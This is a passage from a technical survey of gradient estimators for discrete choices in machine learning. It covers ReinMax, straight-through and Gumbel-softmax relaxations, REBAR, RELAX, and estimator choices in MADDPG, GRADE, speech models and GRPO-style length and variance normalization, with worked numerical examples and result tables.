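ReinMax is still an approximation for other reward functions. It gives about half the true difference when the power in the bowl is 1.5 and about twice the true difference when the power is 3, but the sign is right in both cases. This fits the experiment with 128 choices, in which ReinMax came close to the best possible result for all three powers. ReinMax fails when the reward is flat at both options. For example, the function 3x² − 2x³ rises from 0 to 1 but has a slope of zero at both ends, so ReinMax and the straight-through rule both return zero on every sample. A smoothed version of a pass-or-fail test could easily have this shape.

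Most of the other evidence comes from discrete autoencoders, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a few discrete codes and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Liu and colleagues used one with four codes of eight options each. This gives only 4,096 combinations, so they could add up every term of the true gradient and compare the estimates with it. ReinMax stayed closer to the direction of the true gradient than the other estimators throughout training. On six autoencoders of different sizes, the average training loss was 103.2 with ReinMax and 116.7 with the straight-through rule. The gap was much smaller on ListOps, a test of parsing nested lists, where accuracy was 68.1 percent with ReinMax and 66.3 percent with the straight-through rule.

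ReinMax, though biased, also beat several refined, unbiased versions of REINFORCE on autoencoders. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because REINFORCE uses a single number from each sample, while ReinMax uses a slope for every option. The unbiased methods did better on simpler problems with large batches.

In a 2026 follow-up, Wang and Bui try to reduce ReinMax's noise while keeping its bias small. After 50 rounds of training on a small autoencoder, they measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through rule. They traced the difference to a term that depends on the sampled option and proposed two ways to make it less noisy. ReinMax-Rao replaces the term with an average over several draws of random noise, which lowers the variance but adds some bias. ReinMax-CV subtracts a quantity that fluctuates along with the term, then adds back an estimate of that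 quantity's average. In theory this adds no bias, but the usual code for the average ignores part of a derivative, so in practice it adds a little.

They then trained autoencoders of six sizes, four of which are shown here. The numbers are training losses, so lower is better.

| Autoencoder | Straight-through | ReinMax | ReinMax-Rao | ReinMax-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 codes, 8 options each | 136.4 | 125.1 | 125.3 | 124.9 |
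| 24 codes, 4 options each | 112.2 | 99.9 | 100.4 | 100.2 |
| 12 codes, 16 options each | 113.3 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| 8 codes, 64 options each | 114.0 | 101.1 | 100.2 | 100.7 |

One of the new estimators had the lowest loss at five of the six sizes, but it beat ReinMax by less than one point each time. Switching from the straight-through rule to ReinMax lowered the loss by at least 11 points at every size. On these tasks, correcting the slope mattered far more than the later reduction in noise. The averaging also makes the new estimators about three times slower.

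Wang and Bui also tried weighting the two slopes unequally, which made the results worse. A more accurate rule would need extra information, such as the slope halfway between two options, where the input is not a real choice, or second derivatives, which take too much computation in large networks. Liu and colleagues show that changing the temperature, a setting that makes the backward probabilities flatter or sharper, can steady the straight-through estimate but doesn't reduce the bias as engineers had hoped.

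A smaller bias doesn't always give better results. Gourevitch and colleagues compared estimators on two tasks that steer a trained generator toward a higher score. In Sudoku, the score penalizes the squared error in how often each digit appears in a row, column or block. ReinMax is exact for this score because it is quadratic, and the straight-through rule did substantially worse than the other methods. The second task was generating images to match a caption, with 576 codes per image and 16,384 options for each code. The straight-through rule was among the best methods on this task and clearly beat ReinMax. The score here passes through two large networks, so there is no reason to expect it to be quadratic. ReinMax is also noisiest when it samples improbable codes, which may have happened often with so many options.

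### Unused codes and neglected experts

VQ-VAEs are discrete autoencoders that keep a codebook, a table of learned vectors. A VQ-VAE replaces each encoder output with the nearest vector in the table and trains the encoder with a straight-through gradient. A common failure is codebook collapse, in which the encoder ends up using only a small part of the table.

Unused codes are not by themselves evidence of estimator bias. The bowl example shows how a biased gradient can make a rare option rarer, but a code can also fall out of use when the gradient is exact. A vector that is never the nearest one has no effect on the output, so its exact gradient is zero and it stays where it is. Bengio and colleagues described a similar problem in a different kind of noisy unit, which they trained with ordinary backpropagation. A unit that becomes almost always off rarely receives a gradient, so it can stay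 "dead" for a long time. Their remedy was to raise the unit's constant input whenever its activity fell below a target.

Bias is easier to demonstrate in expert routing. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks one or a few of them for each token. The model runs only those experts, which is the saving in computation that Bengio and colleagues had in mind. But the straight-through rule needs a slope for every option, and an expert's slope depends on its output, so the program has no slope for the experts it skips.

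Suppose a router chooses between two experts, picking A with probability 0.3, and the reward is the output of the expert that runs, which is 1 for A and 0.8 for B. Because the reward is linear, the straight-through rule would give the exact gradient if it had both slopes, 0.21 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.042. If the program instead runs only the chosen expert and treats the missing slope as zero, the estimate is 0.21 × 1 = 0.21 when the router picks A and −0.21 × 0.8 = −0.168 when it picks B. The router picks B more often, so the average estimate is −0.055, and training moves the router away from A, the better expert. This bias comes from the skipped computation, not from curvature in the reward.

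ReinMax has the same difficulty, since it requires the whole network to run. Liu and colleagues report that, in a separate 2023 paper, they adapted their analysis to routing by comparing the chosen expert with an output of zero instead of with the other experts. In the example, this means dividing each update by the probability of the expert that ran. The updates become 0.7 for A and −0.24 for B, which again average 0.042. But dividing by a small probability produces very large updates, an instability that Liu and colleagues warn about in a related estimator.

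### Game actions in DreamerV2

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) presents DreamerV2, a system that plays Atari video games and uses straight-through gradients in two places. The system first trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in the game, and then trains a policy on games simulated by that model.

The world model describes each moment of the game with 32 discrete codes of 32 options each, and straight-through gradients worked well for training them. The discrete codes did better than a continuous version on 42 of 55 games, worse on 8 and about the same on 5. Hafner and colleagues did not know why, but one of their guesses was that the straight-through rule leaves out a factor that would otherwise make gradients grow or shrink over many steps.

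The results were very different for the policy, which chooses among discrete joystick actions. Hafner and colleagues started with a mix of REINFORCE and straight-through gradients, then removed each in turn. With straight-through gradients alone, the system did better than with the mix on 5 games, worse on 44 and about the same on 6. Its average score, measured against human world records, fell from 0.25 to 0.15. With REINFORCE alone, it did better on 18 games, worse on 24 and about the same on 13, so adding straight-through gradients helped on some games. The final Atari system used only REINFORCE for the policy, and a later overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), likewise gives Dreamer's policy loss in score-function form.

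Hafner and colleagues conjecture that bias makes straight-through gradients unsuitable for training a policy on their own. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the gradients also pass through the world model. REINFORCE only requires the world model to predict reward accurately, while the straight-through rule also requires the slopes of those predictions to be accurate, and training doesn't check the slopes directly. But when the actions were continuous, as in simulated humanoid walking, gradients through the world model worked substantially better than REINFORCE. The world model still used discrete codes there, but the policy no longer had to make a discrete choice. This makes the discrete action the more likely source of the problem in Atari, although the games differ from the walking tasks in many other ways.

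## Continuous relaxations and training through softened text

A continuous relaxation softens a choice in both the forward and backward passes, whereas a straight-through estimator softens it only in the backward pass. During training, the program replaces the selected option with a weighted mixture of all the options, such as 70 percent refusing and 30 percent complying, so backpropagation needs no special rule. The gradient is correct for the mixtures. But the finished model has to pick a single option, and a reward function that scores mixtures highly can train it to pick badly.

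### Sampling by adding noise

To soften a random choice, the program first has to separate the randomness from the parameters. The Gumbel-max trick does this. For each option i, which has probability π_i, the program draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and computes the noise g_i = −log(−log u_i), which follows the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the option with the largest total, log π_i + g_i.

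This procedure picks each option with exactly the right probability. Write E_i for −log u_i. The total is then −log(E_i/π_i), so the largest total belongs to the option with the smallest E_i/π_i. Each E_i follows the exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average. Dividing by π_i gives the waiting time for an event that happens at rate π_i. The rates add up to 1, so the chance that event i happens first is

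∫ π_i e^(−π_i t) · Π_{j≠i} e^(−π_j t) dt = ∫ π_i e^(−t) dt = π_i,

with t running from zero to infinity.

Picking the largest total is still a hard step. In November 2016 two groups independently replaced it with a softmax. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, gave the method its usual name, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, described the same mixtures under another one. The weight on option i is

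x_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ),

where τ is the temperature. As τ falls toward zero, the option with the largest total takes all the weight. As τ grows, the weights become equal.

With two options, only the difference between the two noise terms matters, and it has the same distribution as log(u/(1 − u)) for a single random number u. The weight on refusing is therefore

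x = sigmoid((θ + log(u/(1 − u)))/τ).

In the running example, θ = −1.386 and the model refuses with probability 0.2. If u = 0.57, the noisy score is −1.10, which is negative, so the hard choice is to comply. The mixture puts 25 percent of its weight on refusing at a temperature of 1 and about 0.002 percent at a temperature of 0.1. Raising θ by 0.01 leaves the hard choice unchanged but raises the weight on refusing by about 0.0019 at a temperature of 1, so backpropagation gets a nonzero gradient.

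### A reward for indecision

As Maddison and colleagues point out, the resulting gradient is biased for the original objective but unbiased for the expected reward of the mixtures. These two objectives differ even when the reward is linear. With f(x) = x and a temperature of 1, the model refuses only 20 percent of the time, but the average weight on refusing is 0.28 because the softmax moves the mixtures toward equal weights. The average gradient is 0.138 instead of 0.16.

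A curved reward can do far more damage. Suppose that

f(x) = 4x(1 − x) + 0.1x.

Complying scores 0 and refusing scores 0.1, so the policy should always refuse. An even mixture of the two scores 1.05, which no deployed model could get. At a temperature of 1, a policy that refuses half the time gets 0.72 on the relaxed objective, while one that refuses 99 percent of the time gets 0.21. Their true expected rewards are 0.05 and 0.099. Training on the relaxed objective would move a policy that had already learned to refuse back toward refusing only half the time.

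| Temperature | Refusal probability that maximizes the relaxed objective | True expected reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.063 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 0.025 or lower | 1 | 0.1 |

The cutoff at 0.025 is the value of τ at which the reward gained from the hump equals the reward lost by refusing less. The weight x changes with θ at the rate x(1 − x)/τ, so the average of 4x(1 − x) equals 4τ times the rate at which the average weight on refusing grows. When the policy is nearly certain to refuse, that rate is about equal to the average weight that remains on complying. Each unit of weight on complying therefore adds about 4τ to the reward through the hump and loses the 0.1 that refusing would have earned. The gain is larger than the loss when τ is above 0.025.

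*REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the problem by training a single yes-or-no choice to minimize its squared distance from 0.45, the same bowl-shaped function on which the straight-through rule failed. The best policy always picks the same option, but the relaxed estimator settled on a policy that picks at random. All the unbiased estimators in the comparison reached the best loss, and in this simple case lowering the temperature was enough to fix the relaxed estimator.

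The same thing can happen inside a larger network. Maddison and colleagues trained networks of binary units to fill in the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. At high temperatures, the units learned to output intermediate values, and the network did worse once hard choices replaced them. A unit that can output 0.37 passes on more information than one that can only output 0 or 1, so the later layers learn to depend on information that is missing after training.

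### Choosing a temperature

Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient much noisier. These are the figures for the running example, with f(x) = x, p = 0.2 and a true gradient of 0.16:

| Temperature | Average gradient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.160 | 1.6 |

At a low temperature, almost every mixture is nearly a hard choice and has a gradient near zero. The average gradient comes from the few draws that land close to the threshold, where the gradient can be as large as 1/(4τ), or 25 at a temperature of 0.01. Ordinary backpropagation misses these draws entirely. At a temperature of 0.1, the relaxation is already noisier than the method it was meant to improve on, REINFORCE without a baseline, which had a standard deviation of 0.32 on this problem.

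Maddison and colleagues suggest keeping the temperature at or below 1/(n − 1) for n options, which guarantees that the mixtures cannot cluster around a point in the middle. The reward can still favor the middle, however. The rule allows a temperature of 1 for two options, and at that temperature the example above still favors a near coin flip. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the rule's limit is about 0.00002, at which nearly every gradient would be zero. The rule seems stricter than necessary with many options, since the best temperature in their tests was 1 for four options and two-thirds for eight. Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training, while Maddison and colleagues kept the temperature fixed and did not find lowering it important.

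In many networks the bias is worth accepting. Jang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 20 discrete codes of ten options each and evaluated it with hard choices. The loss was 101.5 with the relaxation, 110.9 with the plain straight-through rule and 110.6 with a score-function method. Maddison and colleagues compared their relaxation with stronger score-function methods and found that it generally did better when the layers between the discrete units were nonlinear, and worse when they were linear.

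### Hard choices with softened gradients

Jang and colleagues also proposed a straight-through version for cases where the program must use a single option, such as an action in a game. The forward pass uses the option with the largest noisy total, so the reward function never receives a mixture. Only the backward pass uses the mixture.

The reward's slope still matters. In the example with the hump, the reward slopes steeply up at complying and steeply down at refusing. If the policy refuses 80 percent of the time and the temperature is 1, the straight-through Gumbel gradient averages −0.24, while the true gradient is +0.016, so training again moves the policy away from the better option.

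Nor does cooling remove all of the bias, as it does for the full relaxation. With two options, the average estimate approaches

p(1 − p) × ½ [f′(0) + f′(1)]

as the temperature falls, because the draws near the threshold are equally likely to land on either side of it. This is the trapezoid rule that ReinMax uses, so it is exact for the reward with the hump but not for rewards in general.

Lower temperatures are practical only if the gradient's variance stays manageable. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, observed that many noise values lead to the same hard choice, and that the differences among them only add variance to the gradient. Their estimator, Gumbel-Rao, makes the choice first, then draws several sets of noise that would have produced it and averages the softmax derivatives over them. The program still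 computes the reward only once, and the extra draws usually take little computation.

Gumbel-Rao doesn't change the average estimate, so the bias at any given temperature stays the same. But it can only reduce the variance, which lets the trainer use a lower temperature. A larger batch would also reduce this variance, so Gumbel-Rao helps most when batches are small and the temperature is low.

### Removing the bias

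REBAR, the method Tucker and colleagues introduced, uses the relaxation to reduce noise without inheriting its bias. Let b be the hard choice and z the noisy score that produced it. Let z̃ be a second noisy score, drawn so that it leads to the same choice, and let c be the reward of the corresponding mixture. Leaving out a scaling factor, the estimate is

[f(b) − c(z̃)] ∇log π(b) + ∇c(z) − ∇c(z̃).

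The first term is REINFORCE with the mixture's reward as a baseline. This baseline depends on the sampled choice, so the other two terms add its average contribution back. If the mixture's reward is close to the real reward, the noisy first term is small and most of the estimate comes from the other two, which are smoother.

REBAR gives unbiased gradient estimates at every temperature. The temperature affects only how noisy the estimates are, so the program can adjust the temperature automatically during training to keep the noise low. Each step takes about twice as much computation as a step of a plain score-function method.

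REBAR still requires a reward function that accepts mixtures. Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, object that evaluating mixtures relies on "essentially undefined behavior", because the reward function was meant only for real options. Their method, RELAX, replaces c with a small neural network and trains it to minimize the variance of the gradient. The estimate is unbiased whatever the network computes, and the reward function can be a black box. They made the bowl problem harder by moving its lowest point to 0.499, so that the two options' losses differed by only 0.002. RELAX performed better on this problem than both REBAR and REINFORCE.

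### Agents that choose discrete actions

The methods so far were mostly used for networks with discrete parts inside, but MADDPG, an algorithm for training several cooperating or competing agents, applies the Gumbel-softmax to the agents' actions. Each agent has a policy network and a critic that predicts future reward from all agents' observations and actions. Training backpropagates through the critic and the agent's action into its policy network. This works directly for continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a motor. For discrete actions, MADDPG uses the straight-through version of the Gumbel-softmax.

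An earlier benchmark found that MADDPG did poorly in grid worlds, where agents move one square at a time, and its authors suspected that the bias of the Gumbel-Softmax estimator was the cause. Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, tested this by swapping the estimator and keeping nearly everything else the same. They trained five times on each of nine cooperative tasks. In seven, agents gather food that may take several of them to collect, and in the other two, robots deliver goods in a warehouse.

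The original estimator had a temperature of 1. The alternatives were a lower fixed temperature, a temperature that fell during training, Gumbel-Rao and the gapped straight-through estimator. The last of these drops the Gumbel noise from the backward pass and instead shifts the scores by fixed rules, so that the sampled action leads all the others by a set margin. These are the best average returns on four of the tasks:

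| Task | Original | Lower temperature | Falling temperature | Gumbel-Rao | Gapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 8×8 grid, 2 agents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Food, 10×10 grid, 3 agents | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Food, 15×15 grid, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 2.68 | 3.18 | 2.23 | 3.17 | 4.16 |

The choice of estimator made no difference on the easiest task but a large difference on the hardest. With four robots, the gapped estimator raised the best return by 55 percent and more than doubled the average return over training. Each estimate took about two and a half times as long, but this adds little to total training time if the rest of the training step is slow. An earlier thesis version, *Revisiting Discrete Gradient Estimation in MADDPG* (Tilbury, 2022), included two more tasks, in which agents move around a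 continuous space. MADDPG already did well on these, and the choice of estimator had no significant effect.

Tilbury and colleagues conclude that bias was the problem. Their results fit that explanation, but they did not measure the bias. Comparing two of the alternatives gives some indirect support. On the food tasks, the runs with a lower fixed temperature and the runs with Gumbel-Rao both used a temperature of 0.5, according to Tilbury, so they had the same bias and differed only in noise. Their returns were similar, which suggests that the lower temperature helped more than Gumbel-Rao's averaging did. The gapped estimator changes both the bias and the noise, so its larger gains are harder to explain.

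It is unclear why the falling temperature failed. Tilbury and colleagues suggest that temperature also controls how much the agents explore. But dividing every noisy score by the same temperature doesn't change which one is largest, so in a straight-through method the temperature can affect exploration only by changing what the policy learns. A simpler possibility is that the schedule started too high, since on the food tasks it began at 4, where the bias is much larger than at 1.

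### Backpropagating a reward through generated text

A language model's reward can also come from a neural network, and then the same idea applies. Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, trained a language model by backpropagating from a reward model through the generated text. The version that worked best, GRADE-STE, uses the straight-through Gumbel estimator for every token:

1. The language model processes the prompt and computes a score for every possible next token.
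2. The program keeps the 256 highest scores, adds Gumbel noise and applies a softmax. It takes the token with the largest weight as the output and keeps the weights for the backward pass.
3. It looks up the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, and feeds it back into the language model to get the next token. This continues for up to 64 tokens.
4. The reward model receives the same tokens and computes a score. A KL penalty for moving away from the original model is subtracted from it.
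5. Backpropagation runs from the score through the reward model to each token's embedding, then through the softmax weights into the language model.

In step 5, the gradient at each position shows how the score would change if the embedding moved slightly toward another token's embedding. One response therefore gives information about up to 256 alternatives at every position.

The task was to continue the opening of an IMDB film review in a positive tone. Both the policy and the reward model were based on Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. The reward model was trained on 5,000 labeled reviews and classified new ones with more than 90 percent accuracy. Nel then used a separate set of reviews to train the policy with each method for 250 steps of 16 responses each, and measured the final reward on 25,000 other reviews.

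| Method | Test reward | Reported scatter of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| GRADE with mixtures in the forward pass | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported |

The paper labels the scatter as variance in its table and as standard deviation in its text. Either way, the absolute figures are hard to compare, because a method that produces smaller gradients will show less scatter. The relevant measure for training is the scatter relative to the length of the average gradient.

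Nel also argues that, under mild conditions, a Gumbel-softmax gradient always has lower variance than REINFORCE unless the policy is deterministic. The running example contradicts this, because at a temperature of 0.1 the relaxed gradient has more than twice the variance of REINFORCE, even though the reward is a straight line. The claim can hold at high temperatures, and the temperature stayed high throughout the GRADE runs. It was meant to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, at about 1.82. The experiment therefore doesn't show how GRADE behaves at the lower temperatures where its bias would be smaller.

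GRADE-STE's higher reward may also come partly from moving further from the original model. It ended with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 from that model, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. The penalty was 0.1 times the divergence. If the plotted divergence is the one in the loss, GRADE-STE gained 0.15 points of reward but incurred a penalty of more than 1 point, so REINFORCE did better on the full objective. A fair comparison would match the methods on divergence, or at least tune the penalty for each.

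The rest of the evidence is weak too. The reward model used in training also seems to have supplied the test scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's quirks would score higher even if its writing hadn't improved. The significance tests compare rewards within single training runs, so they don't measure how much the results vary between runs. The comparison also leaves out the group-based methods that now dominate this kind of training.

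Sentiment is also an unusually favorable task. Many words each make a review slightly more positive, so the effect of a small step toward a more positive word usually predicts the effect of switching to it. A refusal or a tool call changes everything that follows, so the gradient at the current token may poorly predict the effect of switching to one. A single sentiment task can't show whether GRADE would learn these decisions correctly.

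Keeping only the top 256 tokens introduces another bias, because the other tokens are never sampled and receive no gradient from the reward, however good they would have been. Usually these tokens have very little probability in total. But if the first token of a refusal ranked 300th, the reward could not raise its score directly. Larger batches would not help, whereas REINFORCE would occasionally sample the token.

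### Reward models and mixed embeddings

Backpropagation through text can't use human ratings or pass-or-fail tests, because they provide no gradient. The reward model must also share the policy's vocabulary, so that each softmax weight refers to the same token in both, which rules out most ready-made graders.

Without the straight-through step, the reward model receives blends of embeddings. A blend of "good" and "terrible" doesn't match the embedding of any word, and the reward model was not trained on anything like it. Its score for the blend depends on how the network happens to interpolate between the embeddings it was trained on, and nothing in its training prevents a hump like the one in the earlier example. The policy also generates later text from its own blends, so errors can build up as the text gets longer.

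The version of GRADE that uses mixtures in the forward pass shows the mismatch. Its reward stayed near 0.35 during training, when the reward model received mixtures, but was 0.590 in testing with ordinary tokens. The training and test prompts differed, but both came from the same collection of reviews, so the mixtures probably account for most of the gap. The gradients also became unstable, with norms sometimes above 200.

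GRADE-STE avoids mixtures in the forward pass, so the reward model scores real text. The gradient still depends on the reward model's slopes, which training doesn't check directly, as with DreamerV2's world model.

### Speech and diffusion models

In *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) applied the idea to text-to-speech. In their system, a language model turns text into a sequence of discrete speech tokens, and two further networks turn the tokens into audio. Their method, DiffRO, scores the tokens without producing the audio. The main reward is the log-probability that a speech recognizer assigns to the original text given the tokens. The Gumbel-softmax lets the gradient pass through the tokens.

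Here separate recognizers transcribed the finished audio, so the evaluation was independent of the reward. The word error rate fell from 1.56 to 0.78 percent in Chinese and from 2.75 to 1.89 percent in English. When training started from a version tuned on a few speakers, DiffRO reached an error rate of 2.57 percent in English, compared with 3.28 percent for DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse samples.

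In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the model to produce speech of a chosen quality, on a scale where the untrained system scored about 3.8. With a target of 2, the reward model's score for the tokens fell to 2.20, but a different model's score for the actual audio barely changed, from 3.84 to 3.77. The language model had learned to produce noisy tokens, but the later networks had been trained on clean speech and removed most of the noise. The error came from using a reward that scored the tokens instead of the audio, and an unbiased gradient estimator would have optimized the same reward.

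Discrete diffusion models generate text or DNA sequences by starting from noise and revising many positions over a series of steps. Zekri and Boullé (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* that an earlier group trained such models by backpropagating rewards with the Gumbel-softmax. They point out that this approach excludes rewards that aren't differentiable and takes a lot of memory when the reward model is large. Zekri and Boullé instead developed a score-function method with clipping and group-based advantages like those of PPO and GRPO.

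### Reasoning with soft tokens

In all of these cases the mixture stands in for a hard choice. Some researchers instead let the model keep its mixtures. A model that reasons with soft tokens feeds a weighted mixture of embeddings back into itself at each reasoning step, then switches to ordinary tokens for the answer. In principle, a mixture can keep several lines of reasoning open where a single token would commit the model to one.

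Reinforcement learning needs some randomness in the reasoning, because a model that always computes the same blend has nothing to compare. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* adds random noise from a normal distribution to each blended embedding. If h is the blend, h̃ the noisy version and s the standard deviation of the noise, the log-probability density of h̃ is

−‖h̃ − h‖² / (2s²) + constant.

The gradient of this expression replaces the gradient of a token's log-probability in the score-function method, so a program can simply check the final answer. Because the model actually reasons with noisy blends, the estimate is unbiased for the policy that the trainer samples from.

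*SofT-GRPO* (2025) draws its noise from the Gumbel distribution instead. It adds the noise to the token scores and applies the softmax, so every blend remains a weighted average of real embeddings. Because the noise has a known density, the method can compute the probability ratios used in GRPO. On average, its models were only 0.13 percentage points more accurate than models trained with ordinary GRPO when each gave one answer, but 2.19 points more accurate when one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough.

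*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* found a similar pattern on math problems, with about equal accuracy on one attempt and higher accuracy with 32. Its best results came from training with soft tokens and then reasoning with ordinary ones. The training gradient is biased for that use, because it is computed for the soft-token policy rather than the ordinary-token policy used afterward. The mismatch did no visible harm here, and soft training may have helped by keeping the model's reasoning more varied.

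## How group-based training weights long answers and rare successes

GRPO divides each response's contribution to the gradient by the response's length and by the spread of its group's rewards. Neither division follows from the derivation of the policy gradient, and each introduces a bias that larger batches don't remove.

### Dividing by length

Suppose a group contains two correct and two wrong answers, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by length gives each token these weights:

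| Answer | Tokens | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 200 | +0.005 |
| Correct, long | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 |

Each token in the long wrong answer gets a fifth of the penalty of a token in the short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

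The two pressures cancel if short and long answers are equally accurate, because the average advantage is then zero at every length, and dividing by length leaves it at zero. They no longer cancel when accuracy depends on length. Suppose a model answers a hard problem with one of three responses, each with its own softmax score. The gradients below use the expected reward, 0.2, as the baseline, and are scaled so that a 1,000-token response has the same weight with and without division by length.

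| Response | Tokens | Probability | Exact gradient of its score | With length division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 20% | +0.16 | +0.30 |
| Hasty and wrong | 100 | 40% | −0.08 | −0.51 |
| Long and wrong | 1,000 | 40% | −0.08 | +0.21 |

The division makes the penalty on the hasty answer ten times as large. The hasty answer loses probability to both long answers, so the long wrong answer becomes more likely, whereas the exact gradient would make it less likely.

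Dividing by response length gives each response equal weight, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes seems natural because trainers care about outcomes, not individual tokens. Without the division, a 10,000-token answer contributes a hundred times as many terms as a 100-token one and can dominate the batch. But the exact gradient does include all those terms, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens.

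### Longer wrong answers

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses as training went on, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspected that the length division explained part of the growth. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", drops both divisions and scales all responses by the same constant.

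Responses grew longer under both methods while rewards were rising. Once the improvement in reward slowed, they kept growing under GRPO but mostly stopped under Dr. GRPO. On five math benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Dr. GRPO drops both divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, but that division is the more likely cause of a change in length.

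The problem is older than GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five popular open-source PPO programs and found the length division in all of them, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. They speculate that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, traced the growth in response length to training on wrong answers. They used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on its correct answers, response length stayed about constant. When training also made wrong answers less likely, those answers got shorter at first and then much longer, while correct answers got slightly longer. The experiment didn't vary the division itself, so it doesn't show how much the division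 contributed. The puzzles a model still gets wrong late in training are also probably harder, which may lead to longer attempts anyway.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, averages the loss over all tokens in a group rather than within each response first. The paper argues that dividing by response length weakens learning from good long answers and fails to punish long ones full of gibberish and repetition. Token averaging raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, only from 41 to 42 percent, but it made training more stable. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) also reports fewer spikes in the loss with token averaging.

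DAPO divides by the group's total number of tokens, which still depends on what the model wrote, so a little of the bias remains. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared giving equal weight to each response, each prompt and each token. Equal weight per prompt, which the paper identifies with DAPO's rule, led to the highest final performance.

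### Shrinking responses in GSPO

Length division can also make responses shorter. GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) replaces GRPO's separate probability ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response,

s = (π(y)/π_old(y))^(1/|y|).

The exponent keeps the ratio from exploding on long responses, but differentiating s brings the exponent down as a factor of 1/|y|. GSPO therefore weights short and long responses the same way GRPO does.

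In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text wrote longer responses when trained with GRPO and shorter ones when trained with GSPO. Only the loss function differed. The proposed explanation is that GSPO clips whole responses, so it discards far more tokens than GRPO, and the usual clipping range discards wrong responses more often than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favors shorter correct answers. This fits the cancellation described above, because discarding wrong answers leaves less to offset the pressure toward short responses that comes from correct ones.

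The remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length. These are the results for two text models:

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | AIME 2024 score, GSPO | AIME 2024 score, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 76.7% | 83.6% |

The training data also affect response length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added a set of harder math problems to the image model's training, responses grew even under GSPO. This suggests that a reward favoring long answers can outweigh the loss's bias toward short ones.

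### Dividing by spread

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model solves a prompt with probability p. In a large group, subtracting the mean reward gives an average update of ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's average update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

This is the exact gradient of a different objective. The derivative of arcsin(u) is 1/√(1 − u²), so with u = √p the chain rule gives

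d/dp [2 arcsin √p] = 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

With large groups, GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, not the average success rate. Bay and Yearick (2026) credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Both averages are highest when the model solves every prompt, so the choice between them affects only which prompts improve first, or improve at the expense of others.

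In a model with one parameter, like the refusal example, ∇p is p(1 − p). The gradient is then p(1 − p) without the division and √(p(1 − p)) with it:

| Success rate | Gradient without division | Gradient with division | Extra weight relative to a 50% prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 0.218 | 2.3 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 5.0 |

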